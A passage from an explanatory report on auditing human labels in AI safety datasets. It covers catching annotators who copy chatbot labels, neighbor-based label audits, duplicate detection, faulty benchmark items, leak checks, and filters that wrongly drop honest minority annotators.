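- **Responses the chatbot calls safe:** Ana and Ben agree on all four. Chance agreement is (0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.625, so they score 0.375.
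- **Responses the chatbot calls unsafe:** Ana and Ben agree on three of four, which is exactly the chance rate of 0.75, so they score zero.

Ana and Ben's scores average about 0.19. Cy and Dee agree on everything in both groups, but each gives only one label within a group, so their chance agreement is also 100% and they score zero. The honest pair now ranks higher because both noticed a danger the chatbot missed.

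### Results with simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on two collections of real labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people on Prolific had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheaters. One kind copied an LLM's labels, another answered at random, and a third gave the most common label 90% of the time and guessed on the rest. Each kind made up as much as 20% of the annotators.

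The table shows each method's AUC (area under the curve) for separating cheaters from the original annotators when the copied labels came from GPT-4. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen honest annotator scores better than a randomly chosen cheater, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Output agreement | Dawid–Skene | Correlated agreement | Conditioned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
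| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The conditioned version led on all four tasks. It beat plain correlated agreement by only one or two points on the three social media tasks, but its advantage was much larger on the preference task. In the worst tenth of the simulated mixtures for that task, its AUC was at most 0.77, while the other three methods fell to 0.43 or less, meaning they ranked cheaters above honest people more often than not.

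Dawid–Skene did better than the conditioned version when the preference cheaters copied GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, scoring 0.96 against 0.91. It also works well when few annotators use LLMs or when each LLM user uses a different model, because the LLM users then stand out from the other annotators.

The conditioned version works best if the buyer's model resembles the one the cheaters used. A buyer who doesn't know which model that was can repeat the calculation with several models and keep each annotator's lowest score. Model labels for half the items were nearly always enough to beat plain correlated agreement, so the buyer doesn't have to run a model on every item.

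These results may not hold for a vendor's contractors. The cheaters were simulated, the five models are old, and the test treated all the original annotators as honest, though some may have cheated. A contractor who reads the response and then combines their own judgment with a chatbot's would be harder to catch.

The method also needs items on which people notice something the chatbot's labels don't reflect. If the items are so easy that careful annotators and the chatbot label them identically, the careful annotators score zero too. If a model is better than people at the task, the remaining agreement among people may reflect their shared mistakes.

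The method also doesn't expose annotators who copy from each other. If Ben had copied Ana's labels, their agreement beyond the chatbot's predictions would have been even higher. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate language models rather than people, acknowledges that its theorems don't cover collusion.

### An audit of 11 safety datasets

A buyer can also compare each label with the labels on similar items. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 datasets for training models to recognize or avoid harmful text. Software converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found the texts with the closest numbers. If a conversation about picking locks is labeled "safe" but most of its neighbors are labeled "unsafe", its label is suspect. The method estimated the overall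 error rate from how often neighboring labels disagreed, and used that estimate to decide how many labels to flag.

The software flagged an average of 6.16% of the labels:

| Data | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments (seven datasets) | 2.22% to 5.74% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.46% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming data | 12.36% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 15.11% |

People didn't verify all the flags, so the average isn't a measured rate of annotator error. Seven of the 11 datasets also contain the same two million online comments, labeled for different kinds of toxicity.

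The two highest figures partly reflect how Zhu and colleagues converted the data. Anthropic's annotators had picked the more harmless of two conversations. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labeled the preferred conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful", even if both were equally bad. They attribute most of that dataset's poor quality to this step. They also divided the red-teaming conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation, so a harmless opening question could be labeled "harmful". The other nine datasets average 4.5%.

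To test the method, in-house annotators checked 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 unflagged ones for toxicity. They found 415 errors among the flagged comments and 189 among the unflagged. The researchers report that the software detected 69% of the errors. But it flagged only 4.82% of the dataset, so the unflagged sample represents far more comments. Scaled to the full dataset, the results imply that the software found only about a tenth of the labels the in-house annotators would have changed. Some of those changes would be differences of opinion, because toxicity is subjective.

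The method is still a good way to choose which comments to reread, since a flagged comment was more than twice as likely as an unflagged one to have a wrong label. It works less well for correcting labels automatically. If the buyer had changed every flagged label, the in-house annotators would have disagreed with 585 of the 1,000 changes.

### What later audits found

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examines 4,200 responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable refusals or helpful explanations of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense, and 43.7% were actually harmful. The crowdworkers had to choose the less harmful response even when both were bad, so they may have followed their instructions perfectly,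 and an audit shouldn't count every harmful response as an annotator error.

*CourtGuard* (2026), which presents an automated safety evaluator, checked cases where the evaluator flagged content that a benchmark had labeled as acceptable. It changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with the evaluator's reasoning. The paper reports that 14.67% of labels changed in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat. The BeaverTails figure isn't comparable to the share that the neighbor method flagged, which was about half as large, because the auditors knew the evaluator's verdict and applied policies from OpenAI and MLCommons instead of the dataset's original rules.

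*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reviewed 311 apparent mistakes by Jev, a detector of AI misbehavior, across 24 benchmarks. Only 79 were clearly detector errors. Another 89 came from clear defects in the labels, and 46 came from debatable labels or scoring. Most of the rest depended on how a benchmark defined the behavior it measures. In one case, a user asked for help humiliating a former partner, and the model replied that respect would be healthier. The benchmark's automated scorer had rated this reply 0.75 for harmfulness.

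The reviewers read only cases where the detector and the label disagreed, so the counts don't give an error rate for the benchmarks. The counts do show that a buyer shouldn't assume either the detector or the label is right when they disagree. In a set of human-labeled responses from HarmBench, the reviewers read 53 disagreements and found no label defects.

### Duplicates and templates

A common way to find near-duplicates is to divide the number of words two prompts share by the number of distinct words across both prompts. "How can I track my ex-girlfriend's phone" and "How can I track my ex-wife's phone" share six of eight words, for a score of 0.75. Comparing every pair this way would take too long in a large dataset, so programs use a shortcut called MinHash to find likely matches. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used MinHash to remove repeated prompts and lightly edited attack templates from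 a pool drawn from seven public sources, including BeaverTails and HarmBench. About 43,000 prompts remained after this and other filtering.

Word overlap misses paraphrases. "Ways to secretly follow my former partner's location" shares only the word "my" with the first prompt and would score 0.07, but comparing meanings can catch it. Haas and colleagues used both methods on SimpleQA. After limiting the set to one question per source, they removed 224 questions by comparing meanings, then another 207 by comparing words.

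A refusal benchmark may include similar prompts on purpose, such as one about killing a computer process and another about killing a person. Automatically deleting similar prompts would remove these pairs, which test whether a model understands the difference. It is safer for a reviewer to read the matches, then either delete the real duplicates or group them when calculating the margin of error.

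Identical items from supposedly independent writers may also be a sign of chatbot use. For *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), language models wrote 420 questions, and 33 matched another model's question word for word. Six models produced the same puzzle about five machines making five widgets, and five asked for the capital of Australia. People know these questions too, so a match is a reason to look closer, not proof of chatbot use. Two annotators submitting the same unusual story about a stalker would be more suspicious.

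### Comparing vendors

A buyer can find some problems only by comparing data from more than one vendor. Besides comparing vendors' prompts, as MLCommons did, the buyer could search for near-duplicates across vendors to find resold items. The buyer could also check labels by sending the same 200 items to two vendors without telling them. If annotators agree 95% of the time within each vendor but only 75% of the time between vendors, annotators at one or both vendors may be copying each other's answers or using the same chatbot. The vendors might also have trained their annotators differently, so the buyer would need independent labels to find out which vendor is right. None of the audits here tested this check against known misconduct.

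### Faulty items and patterns of model answers

One way to find items that annotators wrote badly is to read the ones that some model got wrong, as in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). This works best on easy tests, where good models make few mistakes, so a wrong answer suggests that the item may be flawed.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also works on harder tests. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that do well on the other items should be more likely to pass any given item. When stronger models fail an item and weaker ones pass it, the item may be faulty. The researchers calculated how closely the results on each item tracked the results on the others, and experts read the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 84% of the 50 flagged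 items were faulty.

One of the nine was AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 5,693 prompts. One faulty item tested whether models would write a negative stereotype. The user asked in heavy slang for a graphic novel character, a scheming South Asian "bird" (meaning a woman) who runs a technology company. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better than those that understood the request.

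Scoring rules can be faulty too. The correct answer to one math item was $7, but the grading software marked "$7.00" wrong. When OpenAI's o1 model reviewed 100 items from the same math benchmark, 98% of the items it called invalid were in fact invalid. Most of the faults were grading problems of this kind.

The method needs many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organizations, but they had only 41 for AIR-Bench. The method also assumes that the benchmark measures one thing. If a safety test mixes harmful and harmless requests, a cautious model will do well on the harmful ones and badly on the harmless ones, so sound items could look faulty. Analyzing the two kinds separately would be better. The method also won't flag a prompt that someone secretly had a chatbot write if the prompt tests models properly.

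### Fresh items to expose leaks

A buyer can check whether test items have leaked by having new people write more items to the same specification, keeping those items secret, and comparing a model's scores on the old and new sets. If the model refuses 90% of 500 old harmful requests and 80% of 500 new ones, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 new requests, the same gap would be about 2.4 standard errors.

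Models might score lower on the new requests because those requests are harder to recognize as harmful. To check, the buyer can test several models on both sets. If most score two points lower on the new set and one scores ten points lower, that model probably trained on some of the old items or on very similar ones. If every model scores ten points lower, either the new set is harder or all the developers had access to the old one.

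A buyer can check a delivered dataset by commissioning a second set of prompts and comparing how models behave on the two. The second set needs new writers, because the original ones would carry over their habits. If the buyer also supervises the new writers to keep them from using a chatbot, the comparison could show whether models behave differently on delivered prompts that a chatbot may have written. Each new set is unfamiliar to developers only until they have seen it in testing, so later checks need another one.

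### Filters that remove honest minorities

Most statistical checks flag annotators who often disagree with others, but some of those annotators may have noticed something the majority missed. Suppose the majority label is "safe" for 85% of a project's comments. Ten annotators recognize a coded ethnic insult that the others don't, so they agree with the majority on only 80% of comments. Someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading agrees on 85%. A filter based on agreement would therefore remove the ten who recognized the insult before it removed the person who didn't read the comments.

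Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied this problem using real data. Of the 22 datasets they looked at, only two still included labels from known spammers and were otherwise suitable. One was DICES-350, in which 123 annotators each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. The dataset's creators had identified 19 annotators as spammers, using more evidence than the labels alone. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers.

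The researchers ranked the annotators with three filters: average Cohen's kappa; MACE, which estimates how often each annotator gives the true answer; and CrowdTruth, which makes allowances for ambiguous items. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators. This was two to five people, so most of the 19 spammers remained. Removing more people excluded too many honest annotators and eventually moved the average ratings away from the honest group's. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that everyone was honest.

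The filters did poorly partly because they were designed for spammers who answer at random. In simulations, all three could find random clickers. But most real spammers labeled much like honest annotators, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining labels with other evidence, such as timing and test questions. The spam labels in both datasets could contain mistakes, and two datasets are too few to set a safe removal rate for every project.

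A more complex model can sometimes separate dissent from carelessness. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates a separate true label for each group of annotators, so a minority group that consistently disagrees isn't automatically treated as unreliable. In simulations, it recovered most of the minority's labels even when it had only a quarter as much data for the minority as for the majority. But it was less accurate for the minority, and sometimes it couldn't distinguish real disagreement from spam because too few minority annotators had labeled an item.

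Buyers can also keep disputed items without resolving them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used software to flag doubtful items in tests of automated fact-checking, and people reviewed them. The researchers then corrected the clear errors in one dataset and put the ambiguous items in another. A buyer could likewise publish a safety score with and without the suspected annotators' labels. If the score barely changes, it matters less whether the suspicion was right.

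### Which check suits which failure

In the table, "tested" means a study tried the check on real or simulated examples of the problem. "Plausible" means the check should work in principle but hasn't been tested this way, and "ineffective" means the check would miss the problem even if it worked as intended.

| Check | Undisclosed LLM use | Working to the pay rule | Shared answers, accounts or items |
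|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-annotation of each annotator's work | Plausible for wrong labels; ineffective for correct ones | Plausible for guessing and rushing | Plausible for copied mistakes; ineffective for shared accounts |
| Output agreement or Cohen's kappa | Ineffective when annotators use similar models | Tested for random clicking; often ineffective against one repeated answer | Ineffective |
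| Dawid–Skene | Tested in simulations; unreliable when many annotators use one model | Tested in simulations | Ineffective when many annotators copy |
| Conditioned correlated agreement | Tested in simulations | Tested in simulations | Ineffective when the shared answers come from a person |
| Comparison with neighboring items | Plausible for isolated mistakes | Plausible for isolated mistakes | Ineffective when neighboring items share the mistake |
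| Near-duplicate search | Plausible when chatbots repeat themselves | Tested for repeated items, though not for their cause | Plausible, but only if the buyer has both copies |
| Comparison between vendors | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Patterns of model answers | Ineffective when the item is sound | Plausible for faulty items | Ineffective |
| Fresh hidden items | Plausible with new, supervised writers | Ineffective for careless labels | Plausible for leaked items; ineffective for shared accounts |
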